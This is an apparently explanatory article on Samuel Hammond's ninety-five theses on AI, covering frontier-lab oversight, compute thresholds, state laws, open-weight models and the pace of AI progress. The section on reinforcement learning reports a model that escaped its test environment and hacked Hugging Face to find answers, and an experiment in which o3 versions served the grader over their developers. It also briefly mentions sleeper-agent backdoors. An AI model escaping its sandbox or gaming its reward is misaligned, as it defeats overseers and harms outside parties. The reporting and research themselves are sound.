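# Samuel Hammond's "Ninety-five theses on AI" and their arguments

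## What the ninety-five theses are and how they were received

*Ninety-five theses on AI* is a list of short claims about artificial intelligence by Samuel Hammond, a Canadian-born economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington. Hammond published it in his newsletter, Second Best, and FAI also hosts the full text. He argues for close federal oversight of the few companies that build the most advanced AI and for broad deregulation almost everywhere else. He also wants governments to prepare now, because he expects AI to break many existing institutions even in the best case. The title refers to Martin Luther's ninety-five theses of 1517.

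The list appeared in the spring of 2024. In it, Hammond praises Meta's first Llama 3 models, released that April, and weighs Joe Biden, who was still running for re-election, against Donald Trump. Some of the forecasts are relative to the publication date. When Hammond writes that the last twelve months of AI progress were the slowest for the foreseeable future, he means roughly the year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A forecast he made for "the next two years" covered the period up to the spring of 2026.

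### Hammond's background

Hammond came to AI from social policy. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) profile *Samuel Hammond*, he worked for the Canadian government on regional economic development and held a graduate fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason University. He also directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and has master's degrees in economics from George Mason and Carleton. He was FAI's senior economist in 2024 and its chief economist and director of AI policy by August 2026.

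Hammond was interested in AI long before it became his job. His early essay "Before the flood" opens with the impression that Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* made on him as a child. In that book, Kurzweil forecasts machine intelligence by extrapolating the growth of computing power. *Samuel Hammond*, a From the New World podcast interview from his Niskanen years, presents "Before the flood" as his writing on AI. In 2023 he wrote "AI and Leviathan", a series of essays on how AI could overturn the institutions of the modern state.

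He set out much of the same thinking in a long interview with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution reposted the interview at the end of 2023 as *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, some months before the theses. Hammond told Docker that models trained on human writing and behaviour indirectly copy the brain that produced them, and that within the decade such systems could learn from a few examples anything a person can. He also expected businesses to adopt them quickly, because a general system can take over a worker's place in the existing process, whereas older automation forces a company to redesign its work around the machine. So he quipped that we will probably have human-level AI "before we get rid of the last fax machine". He thought Congress was not looking that far ahead, and gave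 the example of a senator who asked about music royalties after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had testified that such systems might arrive this decade.

### Ten headings

Hammond states each thesis in a single sentence, mostly without supporting argument. When he gives a reason, it tends to be a subordinate clause or a parenthetical reference, such as "see: the EU AI Act". Sometimes two neighbouring theses form an argument. He observes in one that lawmakers set the strictness of existing laws expecting imperfect enforcement, and infers in the next that if AI makes monitoring cheap, every existing law will become stricter in practice unless legislators loosen the rules. More often the reader has to supply the connection. Hammond ends his theses on open source, for example, by remarking that "releasing an exotic animal into the wild is a felony", without explaining the comparison.

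He also assumes readers know several terms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence, or ASI, far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and Hammond uses "unified superintelligence" to mean one such system built as a single agent. He has since used "superintelligence" more loosely. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, of November 2026, he renamed FAI's AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy" and applied the term to persistent, goal-directed agents that beat human experts "along multiple dimensions". Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and "foom" is slang for a takeoff that lasts hours or days.

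The frontier labs, or AGI labs, are the few companies training the most capable models at a given time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is a rule that applies only to models above a stated amount of compute or money. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding successful outcomes instead of having it imitate text. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Hammond uses "open source" in a strict sense, for models whose developers also release the training data and code.

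State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Hammond uses "regime change" to mean the replacement of the basic form of a society's institutions, not just a change of rulers.

| Heading | Theses | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of AGI labs is prudent | 8 | Require safety tests and disclosures for training runs that cost $100 million or more |
| Most proposed "AI regulations" are ill-conceived or premature | 11 | Deregulate most sectors and hold off on comprehensive AI statutes |
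| AI progress is accelerating, not plateauing | 8 | Imitating human text leads to human-level AI; going further takes methods such as RL |
| Open source is mostly a red-herring | 12 | The most dangerous models will be expensive, so the large companies deserve the attention |
| Accelerate vs. decelerate is a false dichotomy | 13 | The path of AI development matters more than its speed; also remarks on Washington's factions and the 2024 election |
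| The AI wave is inevitable, superintelligence isn't | 9 | Two or three US companies are choosing to race towards superintelligence |
| Technological transitions cause regime changes | 7 | AI agents with roughly human-level reasoning would destabilise most US institutions |
| Institutional regime changes are packaged deals | 10 | Markets, government and liberal democracy rest on the technology of their time and change together |
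| Dismissing AGI risks as "sci-fi" is a failure of imagination | 10 | A plausible forecast of 2050 resembles science fiction; also claims about consciousness |
| Biology is an information technology | 7 | Engineers could gain full control over living things, with more bad outcomes than good ones |

### Forecasts, advice, history and metaphysics

The ninety-five claims can't all be tested in the same way. Some are forecasts that events can confirm or refute. Hammond predicts that the gap between proprietary and open models will grow, and that within two years the leading models will cross thresholds at which even many advocates of open source would call their release dangerous. Few of the theses set a deadline, and even this forecast is imprecise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI and takes its dangers very seriously, had to interpret "many" as about half before he could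 assign it a probability.

Policy advice needs a different kind of assessment. Hammond urges the states to modernise their public sectors and to avoid a patchwork of AI safety laws. Evidence on the cost of conflicting laws is relevant to that advice, but so is a judgement about whether Congress will act in the states' place. Some of the advice includes factual claims that a reader can check separately, such as his claim that testing and disclosure are no real barrier to entry for a company that can already afford a $100 million training run.

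His historical generalisations are harder to assess. Hammond writes that the agricultural revolution, the printing press and industrialisation "all feature regime changes to varying degrees", which could include very mild changes. He also holds that rapid technological change tends to bring utopian movements that end badly. Mowshowitz replied that these movements also arise in periods without such change. This is a fair complaint, because we can learn little from the pattern until someone compares the two kinds of period.

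Other theses make claims that no available observation could settle. Hammond asserts that "we live in base reality", not a simulation, and that consciousness will be an inevitable feature of certain AI systems. He considers cognitive scientist Joscha Bach's idea of Cyber Animism the best candidate for a metaphysics after AI.

Hammond hedges several theses with "may" or "could". He writes that humans with IQs on the order of 1,000 "may be possible" and that future breakthroughs "could be fairly discontinuous", especially in AI agents. Years of smooth progress would not refute the second claim as worded. Mowshowitz called "could be" "weasel territory" and gave his probability for the stronger claim that the jumps will happen.

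### The position behind the list

Most of the headings nonetheless support one position. Hammond argues that AI is advancing fast and that only a few companies can build the most capable models because they cost so much to train. A rule based on training cost can therefore cover only those companies and exempt everyone else, including most developers of open models. He wants the government to watch this small group closely, both for national security and because its leaders still have some choice about whether to build a superintelligence. Elsewhere, he sees existing law as the main obstacle because legislators wrote it for older industries, and it will slow the adaptation that businesses and public agencies need. He considers this adaptation urgent because capable AI agents will disrupt institutions even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

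A reader can accept some of the theses without the rest. Hammond points out that someone who doubts that AGI is near can still favour disclosure rules, since they keep the government's options open under uncertainty. His forecasts about institutions, however, depend on agents with roughly human-level reasoning and planning arriving and spreading. The policy argument would be no weaker without the theses on consciousness and biology.

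### Reception

Mowshowitz gave the most thorough reply in *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain't one* (2024), which answers all ninety-five theses in turn. By his count, he agreed with 71, disagreed with 23 and could not take a side on one, about consciousness. He put his agreement on the non-trivial claims lower, at about 60%, because some theses are "essentially facts" and others use words like "may".

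Even the lower figure is a simplification, because Mowshowitz gave rough probabilities for the theses on the pace of progress and the tally turns them into yeses and noes. A thesis he thought 70% likely counts the same as one he thought 95% likely, and one at 40% counts the same as a claim he rejected outright. The spread of his answers across topics is more informative than the total. He disagreed with none of the nineteen theses on oversight and regulation, and for several of them he wanted people to "shout it from the rooftops". About half of his disagreements fall under the headings on open source, institutional change as a package, and science fiction. So he endorsed almost all of Hammond's policy programme but doubted much of the economics and philosophy around it. He also liked the format, which he said gave him a better idea of where Hammond stood than he had of most other people,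 and he considered writing his own version. Hammond added clarifications in the comments under the reply.

Mowshowitz reports that Tyler Cowen found the list interesting but did not share its view. Cowen is an economist at George Mason, and Hammond cites his essay on the paradox of libertarianism in the theses.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said in his introduction to the episode *AI Under Trump?* that he agreed with most of the theses. In the episode, from the days before the November 2024 election, he and Hammond argued about the candidates. One of Hammond's theses is that the worse one expects AI to go by default, the more one should favour a second Trump term, because Trump is "so much higher variance" and a gamble looks better when the likely outcome is bad. Labenz accepted this reasoning but did not think disaster was that likely. He believed stable leadership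 could make it less likely, and he voted for Kamala Harris. Mowshowitz had answered similarly. He could see the argument for someone who thought the baseline nearly hopeless, but on balance he preferred Biden, who had issued an executive order on AI that Trump promised to repeal.

Labenz and Mowshowitz both took AGI seriously before they read Hammond, so their agreement says little about how the theses would strike a sceptic.

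Two other podcasts devoted episodes to the theses. The Future of Life Institute had Hammond back on 22 August 2024 for *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating*. The conversation covers the theses roughly in order, from the pace of progress and compute thresholds to open source, regime change and consciousness. It also covers whether the United States will nationalise the AGI companies, a question Hammond had left out of the list. The writer Razib Khan interviewed Hammond about the theses in *Sam Hammond*, an episode of his podcast Unsupervised Learning. In his introduction, Khan highlighted a question the list leaves open, whether AI will bring a change on the scale of the printing press or of photosynthesis. He also remarked that, nearly two years into the AI boom, nobody had yet found the technology's "killer app".

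## Oversight of a few AI laboratories and deregulation elsewhere

Hammond begins his policy argument by asking whether lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI, the risk that each use carries, or the technology itself. He thinks rules on use or risk usually end up much broader, even though they sound friendlier to markets because they appear to leave harmless applications alone. Officials have to classify every use, and every school, bank and small software firm has to find out which class its own uses fall into. His example is the EU AI Act, which sets duties for companies that supply or use AI in fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. Mowshowitz goes further and expects a government that polices use to end up watching everyone, whereas a developer can comply on its own with a rule on the technology.

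The EU Act is a less clear example than Hammond suggests, because it also puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a compute threshold of the kind he recommends. Rules on developers also don't prevent some harms, such as a hospital misusing a model that passed every test. Hammond's position relies on existing medical, employment and consumer law to deal with such cases.

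A rule on the technology can also be cheap to obey. If safety tests for a $100 million training run cost $1 million (a figure chosen for illustration), they add 1% to the cost. Mowshowitz accepted that officials could in theory raise the requirements until meeting them cost tens of millions of dollars. He thought developers had more reason to worry about failing the test, "at which point we ask why".

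Hammond argued that disclosure is worthwhile even if AGI is far off, and Mowshowitz added that without such reports officials can't be confident that it is far off. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* opens by acknowledging that the world can't see what goes on inside the labs. The company proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides up its compute. But a company that reports voluntarily also chooses what to measure, and its reports are useful to a government only if that government is willing to act on them.

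### The Defense Production Act and the 10^26 line

When Hammond wrote, the United States had a rule close to the one he wanted. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War that lets a president put government orders ahead of private ones, direct scarce materials and pay for new production capacity. The Act also lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence, and Biden used that power in his October 2023 executive order on AI.

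The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, "dual-use" models with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe the training run, state who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

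Hammond considered this use of the Act appropriate because of the risks to national security and the Defense Department's special capabilities. Mowshowitz agreed that the case was stronger than for most past uses of the Act, but he accepted it mainly because Congress seemed unable to legislate, and he would have preferred a new law. Presidents can revoke executive orders, and Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalised its rule for regular reporting.

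Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate its training compute. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out the correction. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was then the largest open-weight model from an American company. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is well below Biden's threshold and almost four times the European one.

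Hammond stated his own threshold in dollars, which in 2024 gave roughly the same cutoff as one stated in operations. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $62 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $160 million, and $100 million would have bought about 6 × 10^25 operations.

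### Whether compute tracks capability

Hammond calls training compute "an imperfect but robust proxy" for capability and values its simplicity. Mowshowitz agreed in 2024. He expected that a rule based on compute would sometimes catch a developer who had spent heavily on a poor model, but that kind of mistake does little harm. Labenz also thought the threshold had aged well.

Errors in the other direction are more serious, and an early sign of them came in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3 scored better than the Llama model on most benchmarks.

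Two years later the same problem appeared at the leading American labs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold that Biden's order set to identify the most capable models. The figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training as well as the first stage, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

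A fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models every year, mainly because developers' methods improve. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model's training compute then leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities.

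Vladimir Nesov, replying under backslashN's post, pointed out that "most" in the disclosure leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. He also gave a hypothetical example: if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. On those numbers, dangerous capabilities still require a lot of compute, but another threefold gain in efficiency would reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10^25.

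Hammond is right in the narrow sense that more compute generally produces a more capable model when the methods stay the same. But methods improve quickly, so a compute threshold that lawmakers set in 2023 was a poor guide to the frontier by 2026.

### Thresholds for spending and for developers

Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but Hammond's claim that testing is no barrier to entry holds only while the threshold is high. Tests that cost $1 million add 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 20% to the cost of a $5 million run.

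A threshold on the cost of each run is no better. At the 2024 prices used above, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations costs about $80 million, and newer chips lower that cost, so an efficient frontier model could fall below both thresholds.

Rules that target the developer hold up better than rules based on compute thresholds. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and instead covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

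| Rule | Test | Does Llama 3.1 405B meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Yes |
| Biden's executive order (revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | No |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | No |
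| Michigan House Bill 4668 (proposed) | Developer's yearly spending and spending on one model | Almost certainly |

Most of the oversight argument still holds after this change. Hammond proposed compute thresholds "as a temporary measure" for identifying the AGI labs, and a government could instead identify them by their total spending. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the leading developers will probably remain few and large even when single training runs are modest. A law that covers a company can apply to everything the company builds.

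Tests of company size are less simple to apply, because officials have to audit accounts and decide which spending counts. Revenue is an especially weak test. Safe Superintelligence, for example, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. Officials also can't use company size to identify a small team that reaches the frontier cheaply with published methods.

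### The case for deregulation

Hammond wants fewer rules outside the frontier labs. He argues that regulations codify how an industry worked when officials wrote them. For example, a rule that a licensed professional must personally prepare a document made sense when no machine could do it. Once AI can, the rule preserves the old way of working and most of its cost. Hammond thinks deregulation matters less for the immediate savings than for letting businesses and public agencies adapt faster. He also expects AI to make enforcement stricter, which he sees as another reason to loosen the rules.

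The same reasoning makes Hammond wary of comprehensive AI statutes. Legislators have to define what they regulate, and the definitions go out of date as the technology changes. The 10^26 threshold supports his point, since it stopped describing the frontier after about three years. It also counts against his own proposal, which needs a definition too. Mowshowitz agreed with the principle only weakly, because a slow government can't wait too long.

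Hammond doesn't estimate the benefits of deregulation or say which rules protect people well enough to keep. Mowshowitz remarked that targeted regulation with broad deregulation would be the best policy even without AI. This strengthens the proposal because it doesn't depend on a forecast, but it also means that the rise of AI is only part of the case for it.

Hammond recommends that states set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules, rather than pass a patchwork of AI safety laws. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California's deadlines vary with the severity of the incident. The frameworks also differ on whether they cover only developers or also companies that supply computing power.

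Mowshowitz mostly agreed that states should stay out of AI regulation, but he made an exception for frontier safety. If Congress won't act, he argued, "someone has to", and a California law could serve as a model for a federal one. His main fear was that California might refuse to step aside for the federal law.

### What California and Congress did

The bill he had in mind was SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and a way to shut a model down. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false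 sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's figures have since strengthened that objection.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold. Large developers must publish a transparency report for each model they release and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain what they do. The law's requirements are close to the light-touch disclosure Hammond recommended, except that a state imposed them.

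One frontier model makes a company a "frontier developer", according to the National Law Review, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies to new frontier models. Read literally, the law requires no such report for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. That count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but so do Anthropic's figures. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

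The states now have the template Mowshowitz hoped for. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, credits SB 53 with inspiring both. It defends SB 53 as a way around the problem Hammond raised about legislating too early, since the law makes companies produce evidence first, which can improve later rules. Dean Ball, then Hammond's colleague at FAI, was one of the report's advisers. Because the three laws are similar, the patchwork is less of a burden than Hammond feared, at least for frontier developers.

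California has since moved beyond disclosure. In September 2026, after several alarming incidents with AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the resulting proposals, under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers, require independent testing at every stage, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Setting standards for all developers would abandon the focus on a few labs that made Hammond's scheme inexpensive.

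Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom urged Congress to adopt the framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". Mowshowitz's fear looks well founded, since California would resist a weaker federal law.

The federal government has tried harder to stop state AI laws than to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A 2026 executive order on evaluating frontier models left participation voluntary.

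The proposal closest to Hammond's whole programme is a June 2026 draft bill from two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would block state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

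As of December 2026, there is still no federal law of this kind. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick consider a federal standard possible but expect the patchwork of state laws to remain. The United States therefore lacks both the federal oversight and the uniformity that Hammond wanted, and most of the binding rules on frontier labs come from states, although he asked states to hold back.

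### Open-weight models

Hammond would leave most open developers alone because he expects the most dangerous models to be too expensive for them, "at least initially". He adds that restrictions would slow the spread of defensive tools, such as software that detects deepfakes or finds security holes. Mowshowitz rejects this point because he thinks open models help attackers far more than defenders.

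The argument holds only with the qualifier "at least initially". Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, and as training gets cheaper, more developers will be able to build models that only the largest could build before. Monitoring the frontier gives a government some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, but no way to stop their release.

Hammond defines open source strictly because weights alone don't let outsiders check whether someone has trained in a "sleeper agent", a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Few of the leading open-weight developers publish their training data, so most of what people call open-source AI doesn't meet his definition.

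Hammond predicted that the gap between closed and open models would grow. Mowshowitz thought this 75% likely because he expected companies like Meta to tire of giving away expensive work and the government to discourage them. The gap shrank when measured in time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 they put the average delay at about three months. As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and are still some months behind the best closed models.

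The lag behind the closed labs can also be measured in capability rather than months. Epoch AI finds that the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year on one of its scales, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. At that rate, a three-month lag equals 0.15 units, but if progress becomes twice as fast, the same lag equals 0.3. Comparisons of released models also miss whatever the closed labs keep for internal use. Hammond's forecast could still come true if the lag is measured in capability, but the evidence up to late 2025 goes against it.

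Hammond predicted that within two years even many open-source advocates would consider frontier models too dangerous to release. Mowshowitz put the probability at about 25% and opened a prediction market on it. He expected the advocates not to change their minds until a catastrophe actually happened.

The part about capabilities has held up well. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers note that frontier models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

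The evidence about the advocates is weaker. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". But he had already said in April 2024, before any such threshold, that Meta would hold back a model if releasing it seemed irresponsible. Other developers kept releasing the weights of stronger models. OpenAI did so in August 2025, after training a version of its model for misuse and concluding that the danger was acceptable. Many advocates thus accept that some model could be too dangerous to release, but few have said that a particular open model is. Mowshowitz's low probability looks better justified than Hammond's confidence.

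Hammond called the open-source debate "mainly a debate about Meta", with little connection to deeper ideals, and argued that Meta's shareholders have no interest in unleashing an unfriendly AI. He thought companies with nonprofit boards and unpaid chief executives have weaker incentives to avoid catastrophe. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. He couldn't see why owning shares would make Zuckerberg more careful, and he thought open-source advocates held sincere philosophical views that had nothing to do with Meta. In his view, Meta was merely the only company "crazy enough and rich enough" at the time to do great damage with an open release.

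In 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot took the lead in open-weight models, and the debate over them continued with Chinese companies at its centre. Hammond had described the market of spring 2024 accurately, but he mistook the company then leading it for the cause of the debate. The change also weakens his plan for oversight, because an American disclosure rule is hard to enforce against a lab in Hangzhou or Beijing that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

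## How fast AI will advance and whether superintelligence is a choice

Oversight of the frontier labs is more urgent if their models are improving quickly. In eight theses on the pace of progress, Hammond argues that the year before he wrote looked slow, but that progress won't be that slow again for the foreseeable future. He expects larger language models to keep improving, although training on human text can take them only to human level. To surpass that level, developers need reinforcement learning (RL) or self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. These methods revive older worries about AI that pursues goals. AGI may then speed up research and quickly become superhuman, but limited computing power makes an overnight jump to a godlike superintelligence unlikely.

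Mowshowitz gave a rough probability for each thesis:

| Hammond's thesis | Mowshowitz's probability |
|---|---|
| The last twelve months were the slowest for the foreseeable future | 85%, for the next five years |
| Scaling up models of human text leads to human-level ability, not superintelligence | 75% |
| Exceeding human-level reasoning takes methods such as RL | 75% |
| People have dismissed threats from RL too early | 40% |
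| Breakthroughs could be abrupt, especially in agents | 80% that they will be |
| AGI may speed up research but is unlikely to "foom" | About 70% |
| Self-improving AI may become dangerous on existing hardware | 85% that it will |
| Slow takeoffs eventually become hard, meaning very fast | 95% |

He thought the two theses at 75% were so closely related that they would probably both be right or both be wrong. The 70% combines a probability of about 80% that AGI speeds up research with one of 90% that no godlike system emerges within hours or days.

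### The slowest year

Mowshowitz agreed that little had happened in public since GPT-4, because the best models of early 2024 were only slightly better. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it with RL to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The company reported that o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities had begun rising almost twice as fast around April 2024. Hammond published the theses that spring.

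A second acceleration came in 2026, in text prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published a record of how well its models, after only their initial training, predict unseen samples of the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). It calculated that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The data come from one company and one kind of text, and a lower error doesn't translate directly into more useful work. Still, Hammond's forecast has held up well so far, and Mowshowitz's five years run until 2029.

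### What a model learns by predicting text

Hammond's claim about human-level ability rests on cross-entropy loss, the quantity that developers minimise when they train a model on text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, the larger the penalty. If p(x) is the true probability of token x and q(x) is the model's estimate, the average penalty is:

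H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Suppose that people follow the words "the train was" with "late" 70% of the time and "full" 30% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these frequencies has an average loss of 0.88 bits. Predicting 50% for each word raises the loss to 1 bit, and overconfidently predicting 90% for "late" and 10% for "full" raises it to 1.10 bits. No prediction can have an average loss below 0.88 bits, because what people will write is uncertain.

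Hammond infers that as a model approaches this minimum, it becomes more like the people who wrote the text. Hammond (2026) argues this more fully in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, on the grounds that learning is a form of compression and there are few good ways to compress the same data. A model that predicts human writing well enough should therefore end up reproducing the process that generated it, which he identifies with the language networks of the brain.

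But predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made this objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). His example is a page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's writer can pick 83 and 97, multiply them and print 8,051 first. A model reading from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to work out the factors. This is extremely hard when the primes have hundreds of digits, even though a computer can multiply them easily. A perfect predictor of that page could factor numbers that its writer could not. Scientific papers raise a similar difficulty, because they usually describe an experiment before its result, so a model has to predict a result that the researchers did not choose.

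So the loss does not reach its minimum at human-level intelligence, contrary to what Hammond's thesis implies. Mowshowitz had a similar doubt, because he thought that predicting all human text would take at least the intelligence of the most capable human, and that a model near that level might be able to improve itself further.

Hammond's claim is more convincing as a description of training in practice. Pages of large primes make up a tiny part of any training set, so a model can reach a very low loss without learning to factor them. OpenAI's early 2025 releases also suggest that RL was the cheaper way to improve reasoning. GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, wasn't trained to produce long chains of reasoning and scored about 37% on the AIME, while the much cheaper reasoning model o3-mini scored 87%.

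It is less clear how much of this ability RL creates. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a model that had only learned to predict text, and the model's AIME score rose from 16% to 71%. The base model may already have had much of the necessary knowledge. Hammond now writes that RL can draw out reasoning abilities that are "latent in language data". If so, imitation contributes more to advanced reasoning than the theses suggest, even if developers need RL to make use of what the model learned.

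### The dangers of reinforcement learning

Before language models, many writers on AI safety worried about systems that pursue a goal too literally. In the best-known thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the world into paperclips. These worries faded when the leading systems turned out to imitate human text and seemed to have no goals of their own. Hammond thought people had relaxed too early. Mowshowitz leaned toward thinking they had not, though he did not rule the threat out.

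Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains how training on success can bring the problem back. A model rewarded for completing tasks may learn to pursue success itself, repeat whatever actions came before past rewards, and acquire abilities that make success more likely. In an absurd example of the second tendency, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 during about 5% of unrelated conversations, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use.

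The incident in the title was more serious. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. OpenAI had asked it to solve hacking problems and had switched off some of its usual safeguards, so this is poor evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use. But it fits the pattern of a system pursuing a high score in ways its developers didn't intend.

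A controlled experiment gives better evidence that RL is responsible. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Each version was taught that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical account of how such traits spread. Its framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. That is still a prediction, but together with the o3 experiment it makes Hammond's warning look better judged than Mowshowitz's 40%.

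### Why AGI might not take off overnight

Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a lab could run thousands of copies of it, and their discoveries could produce better AI researchers. Hammond accepts that this may quickly lead to superhuman systems. But he doubts it would take only hours or days, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

Suppose a research project spends 80% of its time on thinking and programming and 20% on waiting for experiments to run. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would go only five times faster, because the experiments would take as long as before. A similar limit applies whenever part of the work can't be sped up. Hammond also cites "the irreducibility of high dimensional vector spaces", which he does not explain. He probably means that some problems have no shortcut, however intelligent the system working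 on them.

AI researchers could loosen the limit by designing experiments that need less computing power. Hammond allows for this when he warns that self-improving systems may become dangerous on existing hardware. Kaplan's disclosure about the training compute of the 2026 Claude models supports him, because it shows how far developers can get without ever-larger training runs.

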